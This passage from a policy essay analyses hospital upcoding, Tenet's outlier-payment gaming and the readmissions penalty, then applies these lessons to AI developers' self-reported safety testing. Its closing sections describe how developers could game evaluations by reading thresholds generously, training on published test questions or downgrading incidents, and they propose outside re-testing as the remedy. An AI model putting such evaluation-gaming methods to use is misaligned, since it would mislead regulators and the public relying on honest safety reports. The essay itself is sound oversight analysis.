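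The change gave hospitals two new reasons to look for complications. Hospitals used to receive the top price for a 75-year-old even without a complication, but now they had to record one to get it. Recording a complication also raised the payment by more than before.

Dafny used the change to measure upcoding. In a 20% sample of Medicare hospital stays from 1985 to 1991, she compared the paired diagnoses, which the new rule affected, with diagnoses that had only one code. Because the rule moved patients between the two codes of a pair, she treated each pair as a single diagnosis with an average price. That price rose about 7% relative to the price of unpaired diagnoses, although officials had meant to leave hospitals' total payments unchanged. After excluding the effects of officials' mistakes in setting the weights and any real change in how ill patients were, Dafny found that upcoding brought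 hospitals an extra $330 million to $425 million a year.

Hospitals upcoded most in the diagnoses where it paid most. This suggests that money was the motive, since a general improvement in record keeping would have affected all diagnosis pairs alike. Hospitals mostly did not give more care to patients whose diagnoses now paid more, although spending did rise for planned admissions. Instead, they spread the extra income across care for all their patients.

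Hospitals in general responded mainly by upcoding. For-profit hospitals upcoded the most, but ownership may not fully explain why. For-profit hospitals are concentrated in the South, and hospitals' behavior varies by region for reasons that economists have not explained well.

### Pneumonia codes and the spread of upcoding

Silverman and Skinner (2001), in *Are For-Profit Hospitals Really Different?*, looked at two diagnoses that doctors often struggle to tell apart, pneumonia and respiratory infections. Medicare paid about $2,000 more for a respiratory infection. Between 1989 and 1996, the share of these patients whom hospitals put in the most expensive code rose by 10 percentage points in hospitals that stayed nonprofit, 23 points in those that stayed for-profit, and 37 points in those that had converted to for-profit form.

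Patients did not seem to be getting sicker, because death rates fell over the same years. Use of the expensive code dropped significantly after 1996, once the industry had faced bad publicity and federal lawsuits. That drop is hard to explain if the earlier coding was accurate. The large rise in the code's use at converted hospitals is harder to interpret, because for-profit chains may have preferred to buy hospitals that had not yet upcoded.

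Silverman and Skinner also found some evidence that nonprofit hospitals in heavily for-profit markets were almost as likely to upcode as the for-profit hospitals around them, even after adjusting for hospitals' financial distress. Dafny mentions that a rival's upcoding may put pressure on a hospital's profits, so that the hospital needs the extra income too, or that the hospital may learn the technique from its rival. Alternatively, something else about those places, such as a lax local medical culture, may have encouraged both for-profit hospitals and upcoding.

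### Inflated list prices

A fixed price leaves a hospital with a large loss when a patient needs months of intensive care. Medicare therefore makes an extra "outlier" payment for very expensive patients. The hospital bears the cost up to the DRG payment plus a deductible, and Medicare pays 80% of the rest.

Medicare could not directly observe what a patient's care had cost, so it estimated the cost by multiplying the hospital's list price for that care by the ratio of the hospital's total costs to its total list prices. It took that ratio from the hospital's most recent settled accounts, which were usually three or four years old, and this delay created the loophole.

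Suppose the DRG payment is $10,000 and the deductible is $20,000, so outlier payments start at $30,000. A patient costs $25,000 to treat, the list price is $50,000 and the ratio of cost to list price is 0.5. Medicare correctly estimates the cost at $25,000 and pays nothing extra. Now the hospital doubles all its list prices. The bill for the same care rises to $100,000, and the correct ratio falls to 0.25, but Medicare still uses 0.5. It estimates the cost at $50,000 and pays an extra $16,000, which is 80% of the $20,000 above the threshold.

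A second flaw helped the hospitals with the lowest ratios. If a hospital's ratio fell implausibly far below the national average, Medicare treated it as a data error and instead used the average ratio of other urban or rural hospitals in the state. That average was higher, so it made the hospital's patients look even more expensive.

Hospitals began to exploit these flaws in the late 1990s, when the Balanced Budget Act of 1997 cut their ordinary Medicare payments and left outlier payments largely unchanged. Officials noticed that outlier spending was above target but didn't connect it to list prices. They responded by raising the deductible, from $9,700 in 1997 to $33,560 in 2003. The higher deductible also cut payments to hospitals that had not inflated their prices.

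#### Which hospitals did it

To find the hospitals that exploited the loophole, Gupta and colleagues took each hospital's patients from 1995 and 1996 and calculated what Medicare would have paid for them in later years, given the actual growth in the hospital's list prices. They flagged a hospital if it was in the top tenth both for growth in list prices and for growth in these simulated outlier payments relative to ordinary payments. This method flagged 180 hospitals, while Medicare's own method had found 123. Leaving aside the Tenet chain, it flagged 26 of the 33 hospitals accused in whistleblowers' lawsuits that the researchers could identify. They call the practice "gaming" instead of fraud because they could not establish what the hospitals intended, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the Wharton business school's publication. The hospitals blamed "flawed public policy".

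For-profit hospitals made up about 15% of all hospitals but nearly 40% of the top tenth by growth in list prices. Almost no government hospitals used the loophole. Nonprofits were represented in proportion to their numbers, though the most extreme case in the data was a nonprofit in New Jersey. The share of its Medicare patients who appeared expensive enough to trigger an outlier payment rose from 5.3% in 1997 to 22% in 2003, then fell to 6.6% the year after Medicare closed the loophole.

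The appendix to *Turbocharging Profits* (Gupta, La Forgia and Sacarny, 2025) tests whether these differences persist after controlling for a hospital's size, location, payment cuts and membership of a hospital system. With these controls, for-profit hospitals were 6.5 percentage points more likely than nonprofits to be gamers, a large gap given that only about 6% of all hospitals were. Government hospitals were 3.5 points less likely than nonprofits to be gamers in a simple comparison, but with the controls the gap shrank to 0.6 points and was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Their soft budget constraint may therefore explain less than the simple comparison suggests.

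Much of the for-profit result comes from one chain. Tenet had 94 hospitals in these years, and the method flagged 60 of them, about three quarters of all the for-profit hospitals it flagged. If 15% of the roughly 3,100 hospitals in the regression were for-profit, there were about 460, of which about 370 did not belong to Tenet. About 20 of those 370 gamed the payments, or a little over 5%, which is close to the rate for hospitals as a whole. This figure is approximate because the counts cover slightly different groups of hospitals, but it suggests that a for-profit hospital outside Tenet was about as likely to exploit this loophole as any other hospital. Controlling for membership of a hospital system cannot separate the effect of Tenet's management from that of for-profit ownership, because it treats all systems alike.

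#### Where the money went

Gupta and colleagues published the final version of the study in a journal in July 2026. The table shows totals for the average gaming hospital from 1998 to 2003, in millions of 2000 dollars. Each total is the sum of the yearly estimates from their comparison of gaming hospitals with other hospitals.

| | Nonprofit | For-profit |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals in the comparison | 78 | 42 |
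| Extra outlier payments from Medicare | 17 | 17 |
| Extra revenue from all payers | 90 | 60 |
| Extra operating costs | 58 | −14 |
| Extra growth in net worth | 9 | −27 |
| Extra transfers off the hospital's books | 18 | 78 |

Total revenue rose by much more than outlier payments because many private insurers base their payments on list prices. The uses of the money don't add up exactly to the revenue because each figure is a separate estimate from a slightly different sample.

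Nonprofits spent nearly two thirds of the extra revenue on running the hospital, mostly on things other than salaries. The true total could be anywhere from about zero to twice that estimate. For-profit hospitals cut their staff by about a tenth, let their net worth fall and sent out more money than they had gained, presumably to their parent companies. At Tenet, salaries and bonuses for the five best-paid executives rose from about $6 million in 1998 to $13.4 million in 2001. Including stock options, they received $92.5 million in 2001. The company also paid shareholders $923 million between 2000 and 2004. Top managers' pay did not rise at the nonprofits that used the loophole.

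The evidence that nonprofits' spending saved lives is weaker than the evidence about where the money went. Their patients' death rate fell by about half a percentage point, from 13.7%, in 1998–2000, when the extra revenue was only about $4.5 million a year. In 2001–2003 the extra revenue was about $25 million a year, but the fall was smaller and no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. If the money had caused the improvement, the larger sum should have had the larger effect. More of the nonprofits' patients also returned to hospital within 30 days. For-profit hospitals had no fall in deaths, but there were only 42 of them, too few to rule out a fall as large as the nonprofits' in the later years.

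#### What it cost Tenet

In October 2002 a financial analyst pointed out how heavily Tenet relied on outlier payments, and its share price fell sharply. In 2006 the company agreed to pay the government more than $900 million (Department of Justice, *Tenet Healthcare Corporation to Pay U.S. more than $900 Million*, 2006). Of this, $788 million was for outlier payments, and the rest covered other allegations, including kickbacks to doctors. According to HHS OIG, the federal health department's inspector general, the government had also accused Tenet of using DRG codes it could not support, so one company allegedly used both kinds of loophole. Tenet also accepted a five-year integrity agreement that included a review by its board.

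The $788 million settlement was probably smaller than the gain. Sixty hospitals received about $17 million each in extra outlier payments, or roughly $1 billion from Medicare alone, and the revenue from private insurers was even larger. Under the expected-penalty model, a company that knew it would be caught and pay that settlement might still have gone ahead if it ignored the fall in its share price. The executives had also received most of their money years before the settlement.

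Nonprofits were 78 of the 120 hospitals in the comparison and received about two thirds of the excess outlier payments, so a regulator that looked only at for-profits would have missed most of the gaming. Gupta told Knowledge at Wharton that fraud prevention "should probably focus on for-profit firms", which makes sense if the aim is to stop public money reaching shareholders.

### Studies that found little difference

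Mark Duggan's *Hospital Ownership and Public Medical Spending* (2000) is the most influential study to find that nonprofit hospitals act much like for-profits. California began to pay hospitals large extra sums if they treated many poor patients, which made some of those patients profitable. Nonprofit and for-profit hospitals both took more of the profitable patients, whom public hospitals had been treating. Duggan concluded that nonprofit managers were just as responsive to money as for-profit managers and no more altruistic. Public hospitals responded differently because local governments reduced their funding when the new money arrived.

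Nonprofit hospitals also charged higher prices than for-profit hospitals, and raised them faster, in a study of insurance claims cited in *Commercial Sector Prices* (2026), a fact sheet from the US philanthropy Arnold Ventures. According to an analysis from Brookings, a Washington think tank, nonprofit hospitals have no owners to insist that they use their surplus well or give it back.

Legal form may matter more when the conduct is dubious, which would reconcile these findings with the gaming studies. California wanted hospitals to treat more poor patients, so a nonprofit that did so for the money was still doing what the state had asked. High prices are also legal. But Medicare did not want hospitals to double their list prices, so a manager who cared about the hospital's reputation had a reason to hold back. The evidence for this explanation is thin, because nonprofits did game the outlier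 payments, and outside Tenet they may have done so about as often as for-profits. The gap in upcoding between for-profits and nonprofits is better evidence because it doesn't depend on Tenet alone.

### Why for-profit hospitals went further

The researchers write in a summary for Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, that it is unclear exactly why for-profit hospitals used the outlier loophole more. They offer two hypotheses. For-profit managers could share in the profits, and people who care more about money may have chosen to work at for-profit hospitals.

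The evidence on pay is fairly good. The Securities and Exchange Commission alleged that in 1999 Tenet's managers calculated exactly how far to raise list prices to get the outlier payments the company needed to reach its earnings targets. By 2002 those payments made up more than 40% of earnings per share. A nonprofit has no shareholders expecting it to meet such targets. *Control Without Ownership* (Lewellen, Phillips and Sertsios, 2025) found that chief executives' pay and job security depend less on performance at nonprofit hospitals than at for-profit ones.

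Recent evidence from outside hospitals shows that records can change quickly when financial incentives change. In Medicare Advantage, the part of Medicare that private insurers run, an insurer receives more for patients with more serious diagnoses. Grasley and Guido (2025), in *Aligning Incentives or Gaming the System?*, studied an insurer that bought doctors' practices in Colorado in 2017. After the purchase, the doctors worked for a company that earned more when they recorded more serious diagnoses, and its diagnosis-based payments rose by $998 to $1,805 per patient.

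But pay can't explain why so many nonprofits inflated their list prices, since their top managers earned no more for doing so. Those managers may have wanted money for the hospital, as Newhouse's theory would predict, and the 1997 cuts gave them a reason to look for it. Evidence in a lawsuit against Beth Israel, a New York hospital, included a message in which an executive described feeling "a bit giddy" at the thought of $10 million in outlier revenue. A colleague urged caution because she feared someone would notice.

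Her worry points to another explanation, that nonprofits fear exposure more because a fraud case threatens their tax exemption as well as their donations. Upcoding fell after the lawsuits of the 1990s, which shows that hospitals respond to the risk of exposure. Fear of exposure would also help explain why nonprofits upcoded more in for-profit markets, where one more hospital with aggressive codes would not stand out. This remains a guess, because no one has measured how much each type of hospital feared being caught.

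Skill seems to have mattered too. Hospitals that gamed the rules clustered around consulting firms that taught the technique, and one New Jersey firm settled with the Justice Department over claims that it had advised nearly a dozen hospitals to raise their list prices. Larger hospitals were more likely to game the rules. Hospitals in financial distress upcoded pneumonia less than healthy ones, but hospitals that faced deeper cuts in 1997 inflated their list prices more. This may be because upcoding well takes trained staff, which a struggling hospital may not be able to afford, while any hospital can raise its list prices by changing its bookkeeping.

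A chain can spread a gaming technique much faster than a consultant can. Nearly all of the 42 for-profit hospitals that gamed the payments belonged to a hospital system, compared with about 60% of the nonprofits that did. At Tenet, a few executives made a decision that affected dozens of hospitals. Legal form may have mattered there mainly because it let a chain raise money from shareholders, grow large and reward executives for meeting earnings targets. A nonprofit system of the same size with equally ambitious managers could have done the same, and some nonprofit hospitals did.

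### Self-reported safety information at AI developers

Much of what regulators know about the risks of frontier AI comes from the developers. A developer defines the risk thresholds at which it will add safeguards and runs many of the tests that show whether a model has reached them. When something goes wrong, the developer is usually the first to decide whether the law requires it to report the incident.

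A developer's compliance decisions are similar to a clerk's choice between two DRG codes, except that a hospital gains by making patients look sicker and a developer gains by making a model look safer. Suppose a developer's framework requires costly safeguards once a model can give substantial help to someone building a biological weapon. The developer must decide what "substantial" means, how hard to push the model during tests and how to read a borderline score. It could defend any one of these choices, but if they all made the model look safer, the model would reach the market sooner with fewer safeguards. Reporting rules leave similar room for judgment. California's law treats a model's deception of its developer as a reportable incident only if the deception shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe, and the developer is the first to judge whether it does.

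Delays could also create a loophole. Medicare overpaid because it applied an old cost ratio to new list prices. A developer would create a similar gap if it relied on tests of an earlier model to vouch for a more capable successor, and it might do so without intending to deceive.

Officials can foresee a loophole and still underestimate it. In 1988, ten years before the outlier gaming began, commenters warned Medicare that hospitals would inflate their list prices. Medicare replied that higher prices would eventually show up in the ratios, that private insurers would resist them and that outlier payments were too small to be worth gaming. It also conceded that any measure within a hospital's control "provides an incentive to manipulate that indicator". All three reassurances failed once the delays grew longer and the payments larger. Similar reassurances about AI developers, such as the claim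 that their reputations or customers will keep their test results honest, deserve the same doubt.

The hospital evidence may understate how much legal form matters for AI, because pure upcoding does patients no harm, whereas a mission gives an AI developer a reason not to downplay risks that could injure the public. But a sense of mission can also lead a developer to downplay risks, since one convinced that it is more careful than its rivals may read a borderline result in its own favour and feel that it has done nothing wrong.

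The spread of upcoding is a worse sign for mission-driven developers. In markets dominated by for-profit hospitals, nonprofit hospitals upcoded almost as much as for-profit ones, and every frontier AI developer also competes in a market dominated by for-profits. If a profit-seeking rival interprets its own tests generously and releases its model months earlier, a more scrupulous developer loses customers and investors. That developer can also copy the rival's methods from published reports.

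Regulators would find it harder to detect gaming by AI developers than by hospitals. Economists measured upcoding by comparing millions of hospital stays before and after a rule change. Each AI developer releases only a few major models a year, and its tests change from one model to the next, so nobody could estimate its bias from so few cases. An outside evaluator would have to get access to the model and repeat the tests, much as Medicare's expert coders reread patients' charts.

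Medicare ended the outlier gaming by changing its payment rules. In 2003 it began using more recent accounts and made it possible to recalculate payments later and recover the excess. The extra outlier payments disappeared at both nonprofit and for-profit hospitals, while the lawsuits reached only some of the hospitals involved. A comparable rule for AI would have outside evaluators repeat a sample of each developer's tests after release, and would require the developer to add the missing safeguards if the results put the model over the developer's own threshold.

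## Quality penalties and mandates in hospitals

Hospitals that gamed Medicare's payment rules mostly changed their records and prices rather than their care. Other rules are meant to change the care itself, either by paying less to hospitals with poor results or by requiring hospitals to provide a particular service. These more closely resemble safety duties on AI developers.

Studies of these rules address two separate questions, which legal form provides better care on average and which improves more after a new rule takes effect. A nonprofit hospital could have fewer deaths than its for-profit rival both before and after a new penalty, even if the penalty prevented just as many deaths at each. The model of fines predicts this pattern, in which legal form affects how well an organization behaves but not how much a penalty changes its behavior. If the model is right, a regulator gains little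 by setting different penalties for different legal forms, and it cannot expect one penalty to close the gap between them.

### Average quality

Most reviews favour nonprofits, but not on every measure. *Does Ownership Matter?* (Herrera, Rada and colleagues, 2014) searched 5,918 references and included nine systematic reviews of sufficient quality. *Comparing public and private providers*, a later review of European hospitals, summarises the findings. For-profit providers had higher death rates and received higher payments than nonprofits, but other measures of quality and efficiency did not differ significantly. Government providers did not differ clearly from either group.

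The latest large American comparison also found worse outcomes at for-profit hospitals. McHugh, Lasater and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Outcomes and Nurse Understaffing in For-Profit Hospitals*, studied 1.17 million Medicare admissions in 2024 at 798 nonprofit and 143 for-profit hospitals in ten states. After adjusting for how ill patients were, they estimated that for-profit hospitals had about one extra death within 30 days for every 200 surgical patients and one for every 90 medical patients.

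They also asked nurses whether their workloads were safe, and 71% at for-profit hospitals said their staffing was unsafe, compared with 54% at nonprofits. In the researchers' statistical model, this difference in staffing accounted for 40% to 45% of the gap in deaths. The for-profit hospitals had an average operating margin of 6.9% while the nonprofits lost money, so lack of money does not explain the thinner staffing. However, the result covers only one year and relies on nurses' opinions of their own hospitals, with only about nine nurses for each for-profit hospital.

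Other data show little difference in deaths. *Assessing the quality of public services* (Kunz, Propper and colleagues, 2024) found almost identical 30-day death rates at for-profit and other hospitals for three emergency conditions. *Hospital Financial Structure and Unplanned Rehospitalization Following Acute Myocardial Infarction* (Leung, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) found that a slightly smaller share of heart-attack patients died during their first stay at for-profit hospitals (6.26%) than at other hospitals (6.53%), before adjusting for differences between the patients.

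The evidence on readmissions is more consistent. A readmission is a return to hospital soon after going home, usually within 30 days. Government and nonprofit hospitals had lower readmission ratios than for-profit hospitals for all six conditions examined in *Proprietary management and higher readmission rates*. McHugh and colleagues and Leung and colleagues also found more readmissions at for-profits. The largest natural test of how hospitals respond to a quality penalty also concerns readmissions.

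### How the readmissions penalty works

A patient may return to hospital because the first hospital discharged them too early or nobody explained their medicines. Medicare used to pay for the second stay like any other, so a hospital that prevented a readmission often lost income. In 2009 Medicare began to publish hospitals' readmission rates, but the national rate stayed near 20%. Congress then created the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program, which has cut payments to hospitals with too many readmissions since October 2012. It first covered heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia.

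For each condition, Medicare estimates how many of a hospital's patients are readmitted within 30 days and divides this by the number it would expect if an average hospital had treated the same patients. The result is the excess ratio. A ratio of 1.10 means 10% more readmissions than expected, and Medicare penalizes a hospital for any ratio above 1.

Gupta (2021), in *Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals*, studied how hospitals responded to the programme. Gupta is also one of the economists behind the research on outlier payments. The online appendix (2020) sets out Medicare's formula, which in simplified notation is:

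*cut = sum over conditions of max(0, r − 1) × b / B*

Here *r* is the excess ratio for a condition, *b* is what Medicare paid the hospital for patients with that condition, and *B* is what it paid the hospital for all inpatients. Both amounts exclude extras such as money for training doctors. Medicare applies the cut to every inpatient payment, not only to payments for the three conditions.

Suppose Medicare pays a hospital $50 million a year, including $5 million for 500 heart-failure stays at $10,000 each. An average hospital would have readmitted 100 of these patients, but this one readmitted 110, so its ratio of actual to expected readmissions is 1.10. Medicare cuts its payments by 0.10 × 5 / 50, or 1%, which costs the hospital $500,000. That is $50,000 for each of the ten extra readmissions, or five times the payment for a stay. Kunz and colleagues put the actual penalty at five to six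 times the payment. The penalty is this high because the formula applies the excess percentage to the payments for all heart-failure patients, though only about one in five is readmitted.

A hospital cannot offset a bad record on one condition with a good record on another. If the same hospital had a ratio of 0.90 for pneumonia, it would still lose $500,000 and would gain nothing from reducing its pneumonia readmissions further.

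Medicare limited the readmission penalty to 1% of a hospital's payments in the first year and 3% by the third. In the first year 307 hospitals reached the limit, but fewer than 5% of hospitals did so in the third. In 2017 Medicare expected to recover $526 million, about 0.3% of its payments to hospitals. This total was small, but the penalty for each readmission was large, and a hospital deciding whether to prevent one more considers the penalty per readmission rather than the total.

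Medicare calculates the ratio from hospitals' own bills, so this penalty, unlike a fine for upcoding, does not depend on an auditor finding anything. A hospital with too many readmissions can be nearly certain of paying. The penalty is slow, however, because Medicare bases it on three years of patients and applies it more than a year after the last of them. The first cuts, in 2012–13, were based on patients treated between July 2008 and June 2011, and more than half of that period came before Congress passed the law. A manager who spent money on better discharge planning in 2012 would not have seen the full saving for several years.

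Hospitals with more money at stake reduced their excess readmissions more between 2016 and 2019, according to *Association Between Financial Incentives in Medicare's Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program*. About a third of the improvement was regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually bad results to move back towards the average without any change in behavior. Excess readmissions rose by 4% to 7% at hospitals that initially faced no penalty. That rise could be due to regression to the mean or to a penalty threshold that gives good hospitals no reward for staying good.

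### Whether one form improved more

Birmingham and Oglesby (2018), in *Readmission rates in not-for-profit vs. proprietary hospitals*, expected nonprofits to respond more to the penalty because their weaker finances meant a 1% cut would hurt them more. They compared 1,908 nonprofit and 583 for-profit hospitals in 2010, when Congress passed the law, and in 2012. Leung and colleagues followed 4.6 million heart-attack admissions from 2013 to 2022, excluding 2020 because of the pandemic, and counted government hospitals as nonprofits.

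| Patients | Period | Nonprofit readmission rate | For-profit readmission rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare medical patients (Birmingham and Oglesby) | 2010 to 2012 | 15.78% → 15.29% | 16.16% → 15.76% |
| All heart-attack patients (Leung and colleagues) | 2013 to 2022 | 11.5% → 10.5% | 13.0% → 12.7% |
| Heart-attack patients on Medicare (Leung and colleagues) | 2013 to 2022 | 14.2% → 12.8% | 15.7% → 15.0% |
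| Heart-attack patients with private insurance (Leung and colleagues) | 2013 to 2022 | 6.6% → 6.1% | 7.1% → 6.9% |

Birmingham and Oglesby found that rates fell by 0.49 percentage points at nonprofits and 0.40 points at for-profits. The difference was not statistically significant, even after they adjusted for how ill the patients were, local incomes and whether the hospital had an emergency department. Nonprofits started and ended with a lower rate, as the model of fines predicts.

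But this is a weak test of the model. Given the margin of error, the nonprofits' rate could have fallen by anywhere from 0.29 points more than the for-profits' rate to 0.14 points less, and both rates fell by less than half a point. Hospitals faced actual cuts only in the last three months of the period, so the study mostly measures how they prepared. It also counts readmissions after any medical stay, including stays for the many conditions the penalty did not cover, which would hide some of the response at both kinds of hospital.

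Over a longer period, nonprofits seem to have improved more than for-profits. Among heart-attack patients, the readmission rate at nonprofits fell by one percentage point in nine years, while the rate at for-profits fell by 0.3 points, too little to rule out chance. Among Medicare patients, whose readmissions count towards the penalty, the rate fell at for-profits too, but by half as much as at nonprofits. Among privately insured patients, whose readmissions don't count, the rate fell at nonprofits and did not change detectably at for-profits.

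One explanation is that for-profit hospitals improved care mainly where Medicare would penalise them, while nonprofits extended the improvements to everyone. A hospital that values good care for its own sake has a reason to use a better discharge routine for all its patients once it has developed one. If so, the two types of hospital responded differently in a way that the model of fines leaves out, because it includes only one kind of safety work. But for-profit hospitals treated far fewer patients, so a small improvement there is harder to detect. The data also begin after the penalty did, so it is unclear whether nonprofits were already improving faster before it.

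### Which hospitals still pay

For-profit hospitals fell short of the penalty programme's standard more often than other hospitals. Kunz and colleagues examined 3,197 hospitals over the programme's first five years, counting each condition at each hospital in each year as one case. For-profit hospitals had an excess ratio above 1 in 54.5% of cases, compared with 47.4% for other hospitals. The gap shrank to about 3 percentage points after they adjusted for characteristics of the hospital and its area, but grew to about 5 points when they compared hospitals in the same region.

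For-profit chains account for most of this gap, much as one for-profit chain accounted for most of the extra gaming of outlier payments at for-profit hospitals. Among independent hospitals, Kunz and colleagues found no significant difference between for-profits and other hospitals. Among hospitals in chains, for-profits were about 6.5 percentage points more likely to face a penalty in a market of average concentration. Belonging to a chain made no difference on its own, so the combination of chain membership and for-profit ownership seems to matter.

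In the largest chains, those with about 20 hospitals or more, the gap also depended on competition. It was only about 1 point in a fully competitive market and grew as fewer hospitals competed for patients. The researchers suggest that hospitals compete partly on their published readmission records, so a for-profit chain can offer worse care only where patients have few alternatives.

They stress that these results are not causal. To limit one problem, that some hospitals treat sicker patients, they studied emergency conditions, for which patients mostly go to the nearest hospital.

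A hospital that pays the penalty may still have responded to it. Preventing readmissions costs money, and a hospital that cares only about profit will stop when preventing one more would cost more than it saves in penalties. A hospital that also cares about patients will go further. The model of fines therefore predicts the higher share of penalised for-profits even if both forms respond equally. The higher share also means that the penalty has not removed the difference between them.

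Competition had the opposite effect on upcoding. Nonprofits in heavily for-profit markets upcoded almost as much as their for-profit rivals. Patients and their doctors can see a hospital's readmission record, but they don't choose a hospital for its billing codes. Competition between AI developers may likewise improve what customers notice, such as how often a model makes mistakes in their work. Customers are much less likely to notice whether a developer skipped tests of whether its model could help someone build a weapon, so competition would do little to close a gap between developers in that testing.

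### Better care or fewer admissions

A hospital can reduce its readmissions by taking better care of patients, or by admitting fewer of those who come back. When a patient returns to the emergency department within 30 days, the hospital can treat them there and send them home, or keep them under observation without formally admitting them. Medicare doesn't count either as a readmission.

Gupta separated these responses by comparing hospitals that had strong reason to expect a penalty, because of their past readmission rates, with hospitals that had less reason. Hospitals' response to the penalty explained two thirds of the fall in readmissions over the period, and deaths among heart-attack patients also fell. Better care accounted for about half of the fall in readmissions, and the rest came from hospitals admitting returning patients more selectively.

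The selective admissions look deliberate. In an earlier working paper, Gupta reported that hospitals admitted fewer returning patients when the admission could bring a penalty, but not when it couldn't. The paper also gives suggestive evidence that this harmed the patients they turned away. Hospitals were also less likely to readmit a patient whose first stay had been at another hospital in the same chain. The first hospital would have received the penalty, which suggests that hospitals in a chain shared information about patients and protected one another, although the pattern was statistically significant only for pneumonia.

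How hospitals improved care is less clear. Heart-attack patients at hospitals facing a penalty received more attention from doctors and more procedures such as angioplasty, which opens blocked arteries. Pneumonia patients received slightly less intensive treatment during the first stay, and treatment for heart-failure patients changed little. Hospital managers told Gupta that they had improved discharge planning, checked patients' medicines more carefully and followed up after patients went home, but billing records capture little of this work.

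Researchers have disputed whether the penalty caused deaths. Ankur Gupta, a cardiology researcher, and colleagues estimated in 2018 that the 30-day death rate among heart-failure patients rose by 1.4 percentage points. The economist Gupta replicated their approach and found that deaths had risen, but no faster at hospitals at high risk of a penalty than at those at low risk. Deaths also rose among patients with conditions the penalty did not cover. Both findings suggest that something other than the penalty was responsible.

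None of this shows whether nonprofits relied more on better care and for-profits more on selective admission. Gupta split the results only between government and private hospitals, which leaves out the comparison most useful for choosing between a nonprofit and a company. Government hospitals seemed to reduce readmissions less than private hospitals with the same risk of a penalty, as one would expect if they had a soft budget constraint, but the difference could have been due to chance.

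Hospitals improved slightly more if they belonged to a chain that expected most of its hospitals to be penalised, even if they faced little risk themselves. One explanation Gupta offers is that the head office may impose a new routine on every hospital. A chain can spread better discharge planning as well as a billing trick, so its effect depends on what its executives choose. Gupta did not compare nonprofit chains with for-profit ones.

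*Opinions on the Hospital Readmission Reduction Program* (2016) reports a survey of leaders at 951 hospitals. About 66% said the penalty had greatly affected their efforts to reduce readmissions, and 36% said the same of the earlier publication of readmission rates. But 27% thought hospitals were fairly likely to place more patients under observation instead of admitting them, and 15% thought they were fairly likely to avoid high-risk patients.

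### Rules that require a minimum

A government can require a particular effort instead of penalising a bad result. Illinois did this in 2012 for charity care, which is free or discounted treatment for patients who cannot pay. A nonprofit hospital there must provide charity care worth at least as much as the property tax it avoids, or it can lose its exemptions from property and sales taxes.

The law followed a dispute over vague expectations. In 2004 the state revoked the property tax exemption of Provena Covenant Medical Center because it judged the hospital's charity inadequate, and the Illinois Supreme Court ruled on the case in 2010. Nonprofits knew they had to provide charity, but they didn't know how much until the 2012 law set an amount.

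In *Holding Hospitals Accountable?*, Rothbart and Yoon (2019) studied 105 general hospitals in Illinois, 80 of them nonprofit, from 2009 to 2015. They compared the change in charity care at nonprofits with the change at for-profit and government hospitals, which the law's charity care minimum did not cover. Before the law, nonprofits spent about 2.5 percentage points more of their revenue on charity care than for-profit hospitals in the same counties, and about one point less than government hospitals there. They found no evidence that the law raised nonprofits' charity care on average.

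Rothbart and Yoon then split the nonprofits into thirds by how much charity care they gave between 2006 and 2008. The least generous third, which had spent less than 1.29% of their budgets on it, raised their spending after 2012. The most generous third, which had spent more than 1.82%, seemed to cut theirs, though the drop was not statistically significant. The gap between the two groups shrank from 2.2 percentage points of revenue in 2009 to 1.2 in 2015. Their explanation is that most hospitals already gave more than the minimum, so the generous ones learned from the law that they could safely give less.

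The evidence that the law made generous hospitals cut back is weaker than the evidence that it made the least generous give more. The steep falls in charity care came in 2014 and 2015, just after Illinois extended Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Hospitals that had treated the most uninsured patients would therefore have needed to give less charity care anyway. The comparison with for-profit hospitals is also imperfect, because Illinois gave them a tax credit for charity care in 2012, which may have raised their spending and hidden some of the law's effect on nonprofits.

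A similar pattern had appeared in Texas, though. An earlier study there, described in *State-Level Community Benefit Regulation and Nonprofit Hospitals' Provision of Community Benefits* (Singh, Young and colleagues, 2018), found that charity care did not rise overall after the state set a minimum, because some hospitals above the minimum cut back.

Singh and colleagues used tax returns from more than 1,800 nonprofit hospitals between 2009 and 2011 to compare spending on "community benefits" under four kinds of state rule. These benefits include charity care, losses on patients with public insurance, and public health work. Hospitals spent an average of 7.6% of their operating budgets on them in 2011. The table shows how much more or less hospitals spent in states with each rule, after adjusting for the other rules and for differences between hospitals and areas.

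| State rule | Difference in spending, in percentage points of the operating budget |
|---|---|
| Report community benefits each year | +0.75 |
| Assess the community's health needs regularly | +1.00 |
| Spend a minimum amount | −1.06 |
| Offer charity care to everyone below a set income | No significant difference |

Only four states had a minimum, so something else about them could explain the lower spending. Those states may also have set a minimum because their hospitals were giving too little. Singh and colleagues tried to address these problems with an additional statistical method, but no state introduced a rule during the years they studied, so they could not compare spending before and after one took effect.

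These rules applied only to nonprofits, because only nonprofits had a tax exemption to lose, so the studies show how nonprofits respond to a minimum but not whether for-profits would respond differently. A minimum that covered every legal form would require the most change from the form furthest below it. For nurse staffing, that would usually be for-profit hospitals, if the nurses surveyed by McHugh and colleagues reported their workloads accurately. California has set minimum numbers of nurses per patient since 2004, but McHugh and colleagues combined its hospitals with those of nine other states, so their results don't show which type of owner the rule affected most.

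### Penalising results at AI developers

Medicare could penalize hospitals for readmissions because readmissions are common and appear in its billing records. The AI harms that worry safety researchers most are rare and would not appear in such records. If a careless developer had a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year and a careful one had a 0.1% chance, both would probably go decades without a disaster, so a regulator could not tell them apart by outcomes alone.

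A regulator could instead base penalties on the rate of smaller, more common failures, such as security breaches or successful attempts by testers to make a model ignore its safeguards. The hospital evidence suggests that developers of every legal form would respond, partly by finding ways around the measure. Half of the fall in readmissions came from hospitals changing whom they admitted. A developer could similarly train its model on the published test questions, or record a serious incident as a minor one.

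Counting a wider set of events makes a quality measure harder to game. If Medicare had counted every return to the emergency department, hospitals would have gained nothing by treating a returning patient without admitting them. An AI regulator could count near misses as well as incidents, and have outside testers choose questions the developer has not seen.

Medicare's method of comparing each hospital with the average would work badly for AI. A single hospital has little effect on an average of thousands, but each of seven developers would have a large effect. If all seven cut their testing together, the average would fall and none would pay a penalty. A fixed standard avoids this problem, but someone must set it.

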